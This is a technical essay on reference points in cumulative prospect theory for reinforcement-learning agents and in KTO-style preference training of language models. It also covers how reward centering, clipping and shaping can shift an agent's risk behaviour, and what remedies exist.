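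In battle of the sexes, where each player prefers a different meeting place, learning humans with either running average as their reference point conceded to other learners but still played their own favourite about one time in ten, although they had learned that it was worse. The paper attributes this to diminishing sensitivity, with the learned values so far above the reference point that the difference between them had little effect. This can only be part of the explanation, because with an exponent of 0.88 the value function is still more than half as steep 100 units above the reference point as it is 1 unit above. The two learned values must also have been close to each other.

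CPT almost never changed the learning human's choice in the one-off prisoner's dilemma. It changed the choice nearly 10 per cent of the time in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game, and nearly 50 per cent of the time in Ochs' game, a lopsided variant of matching pennies, under two of the three rules. Neither kind of learner consistently earned more reward than the other.

The algorithm is also sensitive to offsets, because the learning human's action values are net of its average reward, while its reference point is a running average of the raw reward. If the designer adds c to every payoff, the average reward rises by c and the action values do not change. The reference point also rises by c, and the learning human subtracts it from those unchanged values. A constant bonus of c therefore counts as a permanent loss of c. The paper does not test this, but it follows from the update rules.

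The mismatch can make the agent switch options in the two-option example if chance replaces the opponent and the agent repeats the choice indefinitely. An agent that has been taking the certain 2 has an average reward of 2 and a reference point of 2. The certain option has a net value of 0, which counts as a loss of 2 and scores −4.14. The gamble has net values of 3 and −2, which count as a gain of 1 and a loss of 4 and score −3.04. The agent switches to the gamble and stays with it. If the designer subtracts 2.5 from every payoff, the agent settles on the certain option instead. The reference point and the action values would be on the same scale if the reference point tracked the net reward or the action values kept the average reward.

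The paper includes the reference point in the agent's state, divided into five bins. The agent uses the exact reference point when it chooses, so the binning only makes the learned values less precise. Because it learns those values from raw rewards, the agent has no incentive to keep its reference point low.

### When the reference point resets

A running average moves gradually, but a reference point can also jump to the current position, so that earlier gains and losses stop counting. An agent whose reference point resets this way takes the certain 2 over the gamble, whatever it has won or lost earlier in the task. If x₀ stays at zero, earlier rewards act as an offset, and the agent gambles after either a gain or a loss of 5.

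People show both reactions. In experiments with real money, Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found that people took more risk after a gain and, after a loss, were especially attracted to options that offered a chance to break even. Their explanation, as Arkes and colleagues summarise it, uses two reference points. After a gain, people judge a further gain from their current position but set a possible loss against what they have already won. *Dynamic Trading with Reference Point Adaptation and Loss Aversion* derives a similar pattern for an investor whose reference point adapts. The investor's optimal shareholding is V-shaped in earlier gains and losses, and its steepness on each side depends on how strongly the reference point responds.

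Suppose the agent's reference point adapts only partially to a gain or loss of 5, by as much as the students' questionnaire answers imply. After the gain, the agent is still about 1.5 above its reference point, and the two options are almost exactly tied. After the loss, it is still about 2.9 below, which makes it gamble.

A reference point that does not reset can also lead an agent to abandon its plan. *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2012) describes a gambler with prospect-theoretic preferences who enters a casino intending to keep playing while ahead and leave when behind, and then does the opposite. In a small version of this example, the casino offers up to five fair bets of 1. The gambler has the standard weighting functions, a linear value function, a λ of 1.5, and a reference point that stays at the money held on arrival. The gambler plans to stop after the first loss.

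| Moment | Score of stopping | Score of playing | Plan | What the gambler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 0 | 0.17, for the whole plan | play | plays |
| After losing the first bet | −1.5 | −1.36, for one more bet | stop | plays |
| After winning four bets | 4 | 3.84, for the last bet | play | stops |

When the gambler arrives, the probability of five wins in a row is 1 in 32, which the weighting function inflates to about 0.10. This makes the plan attractive, because it offers a small chance of a large win. After four wins, the chance of a fifth is one half, which the gambler underweights, so the last bet no longer looks worthwhile. After a first loss, the gambler also underweights the even chance of a second loss, so playing on looks better than accepting a certain loss. *A Casino Gambling Model Under Cumulative Prospect Theory*, which computes gamblers' strategies in Barberis's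 model, also attributes the inconsistency to probability weighting.

Resetting the reference point after every bet would stop the gambler from chasing losses, but the gambler would still break the original plan. The decision to continue would depend only on the number of bets left. The plan of stopping at the first loss scores 0.11 with four bets left, 0.03 with three and −0.10 with two, so the gambler would play exactly three bets and leave, whether ahead or behind.

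*Changing plans* (Barkan and Busemeyer, 1999) compared what people planned to do about the second of two gambles with what they chose when they reached it, and examined how experience of the first affected the reference point. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) found Barberis's pattern in a series of experiments and in brokerage data. People planned to stop after losses and continue after gains, but then chased losses and cashed in gains early. More of them accepted a risk when they could commit to their plan in advance. Cashing in gains early is compatible with Thaler and Johnson's finding that a gain encourages risk, because Heimer and colleagues compare people with their own earlier plans. Someone can take more risk after a gain than without one and still take less than planned.

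Task boundaries can determine when the reference point resets. When Arkes and colleagues added to their questionnaire that the investor had sold the share and bought it back at the same price, the implied adaptation rose from $4.24 to $5.84 after a gain and from $2.51 to $3.07 after a loss. For an agent that scores each episode from a fresh reference point, the designer sets these boundaries, perhaps for reasons unrelated to risk. The gambler above enters a casino that offers five bets in one episode. If the designer splits them into five episodes, each bet scores −0.26 on its own, and the gambler never plays.

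## The reference point in prospect-theoretic training of language models

A language model is also a policy, since it receives a prompt and chooses an answer. Developers adjust that policy with feedback from people. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) brought prospect theory into this stage of training with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred.

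KTO's value function describes a person judging the language model's answers, and it determines how strongly each labelled answer affects training. Training with KTO does not turn the language model into a CPT agent.

### How KTO scores an answer

KTO starts with two copies of a model. Training changes one copy, π_θ, and leaves the other, the reference model π_ref, as it was. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implicit reward is

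r(x, y) = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely. An answer whose probability has doubled has a reward of about 0.69.

The reference point, which the paper writes as z₀, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two copies. It is the average implicit reward of the answers the trained model would give to the prompt, so z₀ is an expectation-based reference that uses the mean. It is zero when the copies are identical and positive otherwise.

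The value of an answer is

- λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if its label is desirable;
- λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is undesirable.

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the average value, so it pushes desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. If the model makes a desirable answer more likely only by moving away from the original model overall, z₀ rises too, and the answer gets no further above z₀.

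The label decides whether training makes an answer more or less likely. When people give scores instead of labels, the designer must pick a threshold, which is in effect a second reference point. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down, so training treated an answer that scored 4 as one to avoid. If every rater had been one point more generous, the same threshold would have produced different labels. With preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues make what they call a naive assumption and label the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable, so an answer's label depends on the answer it was paired with.

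### The parts of CPT that KTO leaves out

KTO has no probability weighting. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such weighting is not relevant because people do not see the full distribution of a model's answers. They also replace the power function, whose exponent makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function. The logistic function keeps diminishing sensitivity on both sides of the reference point, but it is bounded and has no kink.

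Loss aversion is optional, and the weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. These weights depend on whether an answer is labelled desirable or undesirable, whereas λ in CPT depends on which side of the reference point an outcome falls. A desirable answer below z₀ would be a loss in prospect theory, but it gets the same weight as a desirable answer above z₀.

The experiments give little support for adding loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that desirable examples should usually count between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as undesirable ones. When they halved λ_D, so that undesirable answers counted twice as much as desirable ones, the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5. They suggest that extra weight on undesirable answers may still help where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output.

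### What moving the reference point changes

KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it computes an update. The reference point therefore has no effect on the direction in which an example pushes the model, only on the strength of the push, which is proportional to

σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = β(r − z₀).

With β = 1, this weight is 0.25 when the reward equals the reference point and about 0.105 when they differ by 2 in either direction. A desirable answer with a reward of 0 therefore gets about 2.4 times the weight of one with a reward of 2 if z₀ is 0, and the ratio is reversed if z₀ is 2. Answers to the same prompt compete for probability, and all answers share the model's parameters, so these weights can affect the final policy.

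| Distance between reward and z₀ | Weight with β = 1 | Weight with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.248 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.235 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.105 |

At the default β of 0.1, an error of 2 in the reference point hardly matters, but an error of 20 does. Errors that large are possible because the implicit reward adds up over tokens, the words or word fragments that make up an answer. If training raises the probability of each token by 5 per cent, a 400-token answer has a reward of about 20.

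Because the weights fade, KTO mostly ignores answers far from z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can protect the model from wrong labels, since an answer labeled desirable that has a very low reward may be mislabeled. It can also make the model skip hard but important examples.

### Estimating the reference point

An exact z₀ would require new answers from the model throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead estimates z₀ by reusing answers from the current microbatch, the small group of examples processed together. It pairs each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer. The estimate is the average implicit reward of these mismatched pairs, or zero if the average is negative. If the pairs have rewards of 3, −1, 2 and 0, the estimate is 1 for every example in the microbatch.

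This estimate is biased for two reasons. The KL divergence averages over the trained model's own answers to a prompt, while the mismatched answers come from the dataset and respond to other prompts. Replacing negative averages with zero also biases the estimate upward, though it reduces the variance. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the correctly matched answers because people often chose them as clear examples of good or bad behaviour, so their rewards are unusually large.

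They defend the bias by arguing that a person's reference point would be biased too. People do not see everything a model might write, and they would give too much weight to answers they had judged recently, even ones that do not suit the current prompt. This is a reason not to require the exact divergence, but it does not show that using mismatched answers brings the estimate any closer to the reference point people use. The better defence is that the estimate takes little compute and seems to help.

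The evidence that the reference point z₀ helps comes from an experiment with Zephyr, a language model trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of rated answers. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 49.5, and the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 49.0. Scores for general knowledge and programming fell by only 0.1 and 0.2. The paper gives no error bars. The shape of the value function mattered far more, since replacing the logistic function with a straight line cut the BIG-Bench Hard score to 6.1.

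The experiment compared the estimate only with zero, so it does not show whether a less biased estimate would do better. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting z₀ to zero in one case, when the model has already learned to imitate the same desirable answers and the estimate would quickly approach zero anyway.

### Rewards that differ only by prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, for any function giving the true reward of each answer, adding some offset h(x) changes the distribution of human values but not the optimal policy or the pairwise preferences. The offset depends only on the prompt x. The theorem assumes that the value function is logistic and that the reference point stays fixed when the reward changes.

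The optimal policy here is the one that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

Adding h(x) to the reward multiplies the unnormalized probability of every answer by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Pairwise preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference between their rewards, so h(x) cancels there too. The human value still depends on h(x) because it is based on a single reward measured relative to a fixed z₀.

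For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and −1. With β = 1 and z₀ = 0, the optimal policy gives the first answer 88 per cent of the time, people prefer it to the second at the same rate, and the answers' values are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 3 to both rewards leaves both percentages unchanged but raises the values to 0.98 and 0.88. Raising z₀ by 3 as well would restore the original values.

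This result concerns what can be learned from preference data, and it does not mean that KTO's loss is sensitive to h(x). KTO's implicit reward depends only on the policy and the reference model, so two reward functions with the same optimal policy have the same implicit reward at that optimum. KTO therefore cannot recover h(x), and neither can DPO.

The theorem is therefore a weak explanation for why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger when people judged the answers than when the language model GPT-4 did, a finding that Ethayarajh and colleagues connect with the theorem. In 214 comparisons per method, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the one in the dataset 72.9 per cent of the time, and the DPO model's answer 62.1 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred the models' answers 65.2 and 60.0 per cent of the time, respectively.

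### References based on other answers

DPO also fits the prospect-theoretic pattern, with the implicit reward of the rejected answer as its reference point. Adding any amount that depends only on the prompt shifts the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers equally, so the difference between them doesn't change.

Jung and colleagues' method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), approximates this without pairs. It subtracts a shift δ from each implicit reward, here already multiplied by β, and trains the model to classify answers as desirable or undesirable. They prove that the classification loss is always higher than the DPO loss, so driving it down also limits the DPO loss. For a preferred answer with reward r₁ and a rejected one with reward r₂, the gap between the losses grows with

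e^(−(r₁ − δ)) + e^(r₂ − δ),

which is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. With rewards of 4 and 2, this error term falls from 7.4 at δ = 0 to 0.74 at δ = 3. Since BCO has no pairs, it sets δ halfway between the average reward of all desirable answers and that of all undesirable ones, and updates it as a running average.

In BCO, unlike in KTO, raising the reference point δ gives every desirable answer more weight and every undesirable answer less. A desirable answer whose reward is far below δ keeps almost full weight in BCO, whereas in KTO it would get almost none.

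Jung and colleagues tested the shift on a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, by measuring how often a judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-3.5. The shift raised the win rate from 12.18 to 13.75 per cent. When they also reweighted the data so that both labels covered similar prompts, the shift raised it from 14.84 to 16.16 per cent. They do not consider the improvement from the shift alone significant. Their comparisons between BCO and KTO change the loss as well as the reference point, so we cannot tell from them which reference point is better.

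### Moving the reference model

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, reintroduce probability weighting. They assume that people distort the probabilities of texts in the same way as the probabilities of money prizes. Under further assumptions, they show that randomly rejecting some tokens during training can imitate this distortion, and that limiting each token's probability ratio to a fixed range is a special case of such rejection. Their method uses this special case, keeping each token's log-ratio between −1.5 and 1.5. The method is only loosely related to CPT because it never computes a decision weight.

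It also replaces the reference model every k steps with a recent copy of the trained model. This changes the rewards themselves, because r measures only the change since that copy. With k = 1, r reflects only the latest update, so earlier gains and losses no longer count, much as when an agent's reference point resets.

The next table shows their results for KTO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, and online training uses answers the model recently produced. A judge compared the final models' answers with those of a stronger model, and the adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers.

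| Training | Adjusted win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline KTO | 17.40 | 14.13 | 1,658 |
| Offline KTO with Humanline | 22.19 | 14.70 | 1,407 |
| Online KTO | 22.45 | 19.47 | 1,744 |
| Online KTO with Humanline | 22.79 | 18.78 | 1,663 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that Humanline closes the gap between offline and online training. For KTO, this holds only for the adjusted win rate, because the raw rate barely changed. But when the offline answers came from a different model, Humanline also improved the raw rate, from 15.28 to 20.30 per cent.

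Most of the benefit came from replacing the reference model. Replacing it every four steps worked as well as replacing it every step, but copying the trained model after each update, so that the two models were identical, gave worse results. On mathematics problems, which used a different training method, training collapsed when the reference was replaced every step but worked when it was replaced every 12 to 24 steps. A designer therefore has to tune the replacement interval for each task.

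### A reference point for each step

Some newer methods give each part of an answer its own reference point. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) labels every step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect and compares the step's implicit reward with a KL divergence for that step. It adds the resulting loss to the ordinary KTO loss for the whole answer. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems rose from 53.4 to 63.2 per cent. That gain combines the effects of the step labels and the step references, so we can infer little from it about the references alone.

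Scoring steps separately changes the weights, for the same reason that per-step objectives differ from whole-return ones. For example, with β = 1, a solution might have one step that scores 2 above its reference and another that scores 2 below. The solution as a whole is then at its reference and has a weight of 0.25, whereas each step scored separately has a weight of 0.105.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programs, with automatic tests for each function. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved in a difficult programming test rose from 11.5 per cent with KTO to 12.8 per cent. One ablation suggests that the labels were responsible, because ignoring functions whose label disagreed with that of the whole program brought the score back to 11.5 per cent, although the remaining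 functions still had their own reference point. The other main ablations vary the weight of the step loss and the minimum number of labelled functions, but not the reference formula. There seems to be no published test that changes only the step-level reference.

### Where these methods stand now

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But in Liu and colleagues' later experiments, KTO had a lower adjusted win rate than DPO in all four settings, by 0.7 points in ordinary offline training and 2.5 in online training. They also report a growing consensus that online methods can perform better than offline ones, though they need more computing and are less stable.

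Researchers still use KTO where feedback consists of single labels, and they continue to adapt it. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends it to diffusion models and keeps a separate KL reference for each prompt. *ToolRec* (2026), which trains assistants on personal devices to suggest queries, describes a single reference averaged over the whole dataset. The two definitions can give the same answer different weights. If the KL is 10 on one prompt and 0 on another, the per-prompt references are 10 and 0, while an equal average gives 5 for both.

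Other researchers question the use of the reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that even a strong reference model gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs. Improvement relative to such a model can be misleading. If training raises the probability of a good answer from 1 to 4 per cent and lowers that of a bad one from 10 to 5 per cent, the good answer has a positive implicit reward and the bad one a negative reward, but the model still gives the bad answer more often. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) drop the reference model and train directly on the answers' probabilities. They report better results than DPO but do not compare their method with KTO.

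## Keeping the specified behaviour stable

A designer who gives an agent a CPT objective is specifying an attitude to risk. There is a simple argument that ordinary engineering makes this kind of specification fragile:

1. Engineers routinely centre, normalise, clip and shape rewards.
2. These steps can move outcomes relative to the reference point.
3. Designers often leave the reference point implicit, so nobody moves it to match.
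4. An agent's attitude to risk can therefore change without anyone intending it.

### How often engineers change rewards

The best-documented of these steps is reward centering, which subtracts a running average of past rewards from each new reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies it in tasks that never end, where the expected discounted return from every state includes the same large amount, r̄/(1 − γ), with r̄ being the policy's average reward per step. The agent has to learn this amount even though it doesn't help in choosing between actions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent goes round a loop of three states and receives a reward of 3 once per lap. With γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 before centering, and 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 after.

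Naik and colleagues also added constants between −8 and 8 to every reward in a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a set of servers. The constants do not change which policy is best, but ordinary Q-learning learned at very different rates depending on the constant. When rewards were centred, it learned at about the same rate with each one. Engineers therefore have a good reason to centre rewards. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested the method with several algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games, and reports an average improvement of 10.76 per cent in one comparison on the robots. *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) applies the idea to driving.

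Shaping is common too. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues note in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) that designers often add auxiliary rewards when the main reward is rare. Many of these additions are not guaranteed to leave the specified behaviour unchanged, even when the objective is expected reward. Wang and colleagues say this of their own rewards, which are written by a language model and can include penalties for making no progress. Clipping, which limits each reward to a range such as −1 to 1, was used to train the first deep Q-learning agents for Atari games.

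All this evidence comes from agents that maximise expected reward. CPT agents that score whole returns have mostly been trained on episodic tasks, and Naik and colleagues warn against centering in such tasks. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, centering turns every reward into zero, so all policies become equally good. The risk is greatest when an engineer trains a CPT agent with software written for expected reward, which may already include some of these operations.

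### Which changes matter to a CPT agent

In episodes of fixed length, centering lowers every return by roughly the agent's own average return. If x₀ stays at zero, that average becomes the effective reference point. The shift can be large, as in the job-selection task with γ = 0.99, where the values Q-learning typically learned fell from about 268 to 0.4. If an agent evaluated such returns relative to zero, almost all of them would be large gains before centering, and the value function is nearly straight for large gains. After centering, the returns would be a mixture of gains and losses, so loss aversion would start to matter.

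Centering can also hide real losses. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a certain −3 and an even chance of 0 or −5. With the reference point x₀ = 0, it gambles. Centering moves the reference point to the agent's average return, which is between −3 and −2.5 whichever option it takes. The agent prefers the certain −3 for any reference point in that range, although the designer may have wanted it to treat −3 as a loss.

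Normalisation that only rescales the rewards is harmless when x₀ is zero and the exponents for gains and losses are equal. Many schemes also subtract a mean, which has the same effect as centering. With a fixed start state, potential-based shaping has an effect only through the potential of that state. Shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, but Bahrpeyma notes that one should not assume this for policies that depend on the absolute level of those values.

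Clipping is largely a separate issue. If an engineer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the certain 2 becomes 1 and the gamble of 5 or 0 becomes an even chance of 1 or 0. Even an agent that maximises expected reward then switches to the certain option. Moving the reference point cannot undo this, because the agent can no longer distinguish a reward of 2 from one of 5.

### What designers leave out

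Published work usually states the reference point. Lepel and Barakat include it in the definition of their objective and give its value in their experiments, which is 0 in the two-option experiment and 1 in a grid where a safe step has a reward of -10 and the goal a reward of 50,000. They do not explain the choice of 1, but it probably makes little difference with returns that large. The claim that designers leave the reference point implicit is therefore too strong.

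A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A statement such as "x₀ = 0" does not specify whether the zero refers to the original, centred or shaped rewards. These are the same only if nobody has processed the rewards, and someone may add a processing step long after the designer chose x₀. The weaker argument still works for centring, normalisation that subtracts a mean, and shaping with a nonzero initial potential.

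### Is the sensitivity a fault?

Defenders of CPT can reply that the reference point is part of the specification and that the agent's behaviour is supposed to depend on it. In Lepel and Barakat's example of a system for personalised pain treatment, a fall in pain from 7 to 5 means something different to a patient whose reference level is 3 than to one whose level is 5. Treating these patients alike would defeat the purpose of using CPT.

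This is a good reply when the outcomes themselves change. If a new tax takes 5 from every return, people really are worse off, and a CPT agent that acts for them should perhaps take more risk. The reply does not cover changes in how the software records the same outcomes. For example, the software might start subtracting 5 from every pain score so that the average patient scores zero. For the patient with a reference level of 3, a pain level of 5 used to count as a loss of 2. It is now recorded as 0, which counts as a gain of 3, even though the patient feels the same.

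So the defence works only if the designer states the reference point and moves it whenever the way rewards are recorded changes. A designer who is used to expected-reward agents, whose behaviour stays the same when a constant is added to every return, may not think to do this.

### Moving the reference point with the rewards

The most direct remedy is to record the reference point in the units of the original reward and to transform it along with the rewards. Suppose the software subtracts c from each reward, multiplies the result by a positive k and then adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of zero at the end. An episode of T steps now returns

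G′ = k(G − cS) − Φ(s₀), where S = 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1).

The matching reference point is

x₀′ = k(x₀ − cS) − Φ(s₀).

Subtracting x₀′ from G′ gives G′ − x₀′ = k(G − x₀). Every gain stays a gain and every loss a loss, and if the exponents are equal, the ranking does not change.

The new reference point depends on the episode's length. In the four-state example, where gambling takes one more step than playing safe, subtracting 1 from each reward changes the safe return to 1 and the gamble's returns to 3 and −2. The reference point has to be −1 for the one-step episode and −2 for the two-step episodes, which restores the differences between return and reference point to 2, 5 and 0. If the designer used −1 for both, the gamble would count as an even chance of 4 or −1, and its score would drop from 1.73 to 0.40.

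A running average changes from step to step, so the software would have to add up the discounted amounts it had subtracted. Keeping the original rewards and computing the CPT value from them is usually easier. The processed rewards can still go to parts of the algorithm that need them, such as a network that estimates values. The written specification should then identify the scale, for example "x₀ = 0 dollars, measured on the unprocessed total for one episode".

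### Putting accumulated reward in the state

Another remedy is to include the reward collected so far in the agent's state, so that the designer can add hints without changing the reference point. An agent whose objective depends on its total return often needs this information anyway. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that rewards based only on the ordinary state and action cannot express any of the standard risk-averse utility functions.

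Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent needs to remember only the current state, the accumulated reward and the time. They take any policy that uses the full history and calculate how often it chooses each action for each combination of these three. They then define a new policy that chooses actions with those frequencies. Both policies start in the same situation. If they reach every combination of state and accumulated reward equally often at one step, they also do so at the next, because the probabilities of the next state and total depend only on the current state, total and action. They therefore have the same distribution of returns and the same CPT value. The proof assumes a fixed number of steps and a reward that the state and action determine, but extra states can represent random rewards.

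If the agent does not distort probabilities, the enlarged state also turns the problem into an ordinary one. Take γ = 1 and let z be the accumulated reward minus the reference point, so that z starts at −x₀ and ends at G − x₀. At each step, the designer replaces the reward by the change in its transformed total:

v(z_(t+1)) − v(z_t).

Over an episode, the new rewards telescope to v(G − x₀) − v(−x₀). The second term is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum of the new rewards is the same as maximising the expected value of v(G − x₀), which is the CPT value without probability weighting. The new rewards depend only on the enlarged state and the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with expected reward as its objective.

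The theorem of Ng and colleagues now applies. The designer can choose any potential Ψ(s, z) that is zero at the end of an episode and add Ψ(s′, z′) − Ψ(s, z) to each new reward. This lowers the total by Ψ(s₀, −x₀) for every policy. Random start states don't change how policies rank, because the objective is now an expectation. The running total z must include only the original rewards. If it also included the shaping terms, the agent would transform them together with the rewards, and shaping could again change which policy is optimal.

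In the four-state example with a target of x₀ = 3 and undistorted probabilities, the total z starts at −3, where v is −5.92. Playing safe raises z to −1, which earns a new reward of 3.67. Gambling earns 7.76 from Good and nothing from Bad, an average of 3.88, so the agent gambles. If the designer gives Good a potential of 4, the agent receives 4 on arriving there and 3.76 on leaving, so gambling still averages 3.88.

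*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly extends the invariance result to potentials that depend on the states an agent has visited. Potentials that depend on actions are riskier. According to Forbes and colleagues, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to convert any reward into an action-dependent potential, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy.

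Ávila Pires and colleagues give a version for discounted tasks. The running total, their stock, becomes (z + r)/γ after each reward r, and the new reward is

αv(z_(t+1)) − v(z_t).

This works for expected utilities if v(0) = 0 and v(γz) = αv(z) for every z. The standard value function meets both conditions with α = γ^0.88, so a discount factor of 0.99 becomes about 0.991. The designer must also use α instead of γ in the shaping terms, or they will not cancel. For tasks that never end, the guarantee also requires the slope of v to be bounded. The standard function's slope is unbounded near zero, so the designer would have to smooth it there.

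### Baselines when the agent weights probabilities

Probability weighting makes this conversion impossible. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no reward on the enlarged state can reproduce an objective that is not an expected utility. An example by Lepel and Barakat shows why. One action gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. They use a linear value function and a weighting function that exaggerates small probabilities. Always taking the first action scores 1, always taking the second scores 1.08, and taking the second with probability 0.2 scores 1.19. Under expected reward, a mixture of two actions can never score more than the better one, whatever rewards the designer assigns.

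The designer can still help the agent learn through a baseline, an amount that the learning algorithm subtracts to reduce noise. In a policy-gradient algorithm, the agent runs some episodes and then makes the actions in each one more or less likely, in proportion to a weight. For expected reward, the weight is the return G. Lepel and Barakat prove that for a CPT value J it is a transformed return φ(G):

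∇J = E[φ(G) Σ ∇log π(a_t | h_t)].

Here π(a_t | h_t) is the probability of the chosen action given the history, and the gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters. For a gain,

φ(G) = ∫ w⁺′(P(v(G* − x₀) > u)) du,

where u runs from 0 to v(G − x₀) and G* is the return of another episode under the same policy. A loss has the corresponding negative integral with w⁻. Apart from a constant, φ(G) measures how much the CPT value would rise if that return became slightly more likely.

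Subtracting a constant B from φ(G) leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term is −B times the average of Σ ∇log π(a_t | h_t), which is zero because the probabilities of all possible episodes sum to 1 under any policy. However, subtracting B from the return before the transformation raises the effective reference point by B, so the agent learns a different objective.

The next table shows both operations for the choice between a certain −3 and an even chance of 0 or −5. The agent has the standard parameters and x₀ = 0, and it currently picks each option half the time.

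| Baseline | Weight of the certain option | Average weight of the gamble | Update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.77 | −3.57 | gamble |
| Average weight of −4.17, subtracted after the transformation | −0.60 | 0.60 | gamble |
| Average return of −2.75, subtracted before the transformation | −0.54 | −0.95 | certain |

The gap between the options is 1.21 in the first two rows. In the last row it is 0.41 in the opposite direction, so a routine step to reduce noise reverses what the agent learns.

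Lepel and Barakat's algorithm already samples a separate batch of episodes to estimate the probabilities inside φ. The designer can compute the baseline from that batch, which keeps it independent of the episodes in the update. A baseline may also vary with the state and the accumulated reward, but not with the action the agent is about to take, so a potential can serve as a baseline here. Gupta and colleagues prove the corresponding result for expected reward, where potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. They also show that shaping can make the updates noisier, so a poor guess at the potential may slow learning without biasing it.

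### Giving up the outside reference point

A designer who does not want to keep track of offsets can choose an objective that ignores them, such as exponential utility or CVaR. These objectives have no separate treatment of gains and losses. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory*, study a measure that keeps part of it. Stated for rewards instead of financial losses, the measure scores a policy by the level m at which

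CPT(G; m) = 0.

The agent can rank options by m, the reference point at which an option's weighted gains and losses balance exactly. If every return rises by b, each option's m also rises by b, so the ranking stays the same. With the standard prospect-theory parameters, an even chance of 5 or 0 has an m of 1.34, so the agent prefers a certain 2 at every offset.

The agent still weighs losses more heavily than gains, but only relative to a reference point set by the policy's own returns. It cannot respond to an outside standard such as last year's income or the money needed for rent. This measure is therefore suitable only if the designer doesn't need the agent to respond to such a standard.

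Zhang and Xu also allow for uncertainty about the value and weighting functions. Their method considers a set of plausible functions and uses the most pessimistic result. Adding an offset still changes that result by the same amount. The method may suit a designer who has only rough estimates of people's preferences, but it makes the agent more cautious.

### Sweeping the offset

A designer can test the chosen remedy by adding a range of constants to the rewards and seeing how they affect the CPT agent's choices. Naik and colleagues used the same method to see how such constants affected learning.

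The test needs two sweeps. In the first, the designer adds the same offset to every return, varies that offset while keeping x₀ fixed, and records the range around zero over which the chosen policy remains the best. In the second, the designer also moves x₀ by the same amount as the offset. The best policy should then stay the same, and if it changes, some part of the software is using the wrong reward scale. Each sweep can reuse one set of sampled returns for each candidate policy, because an offset adds the same amount to every return.

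In the two-option example with x₀ = 0, the first sweep gives the range found earlier, in which the agent chooses the certain 2 for offsets from about −2.6 to 1.5. The designer can compare this range with the changes they expect to make. Centering on the certain option's return is an offset of −2, which is within the range, but shaping with a potential of −2 at the start is an offset of 2, which is outside it. If the same choice came at the start of a never-ending discounted task with γ = 0.99, adding a constant of just over 0.015 to the reward at each step would make the agent gamble.

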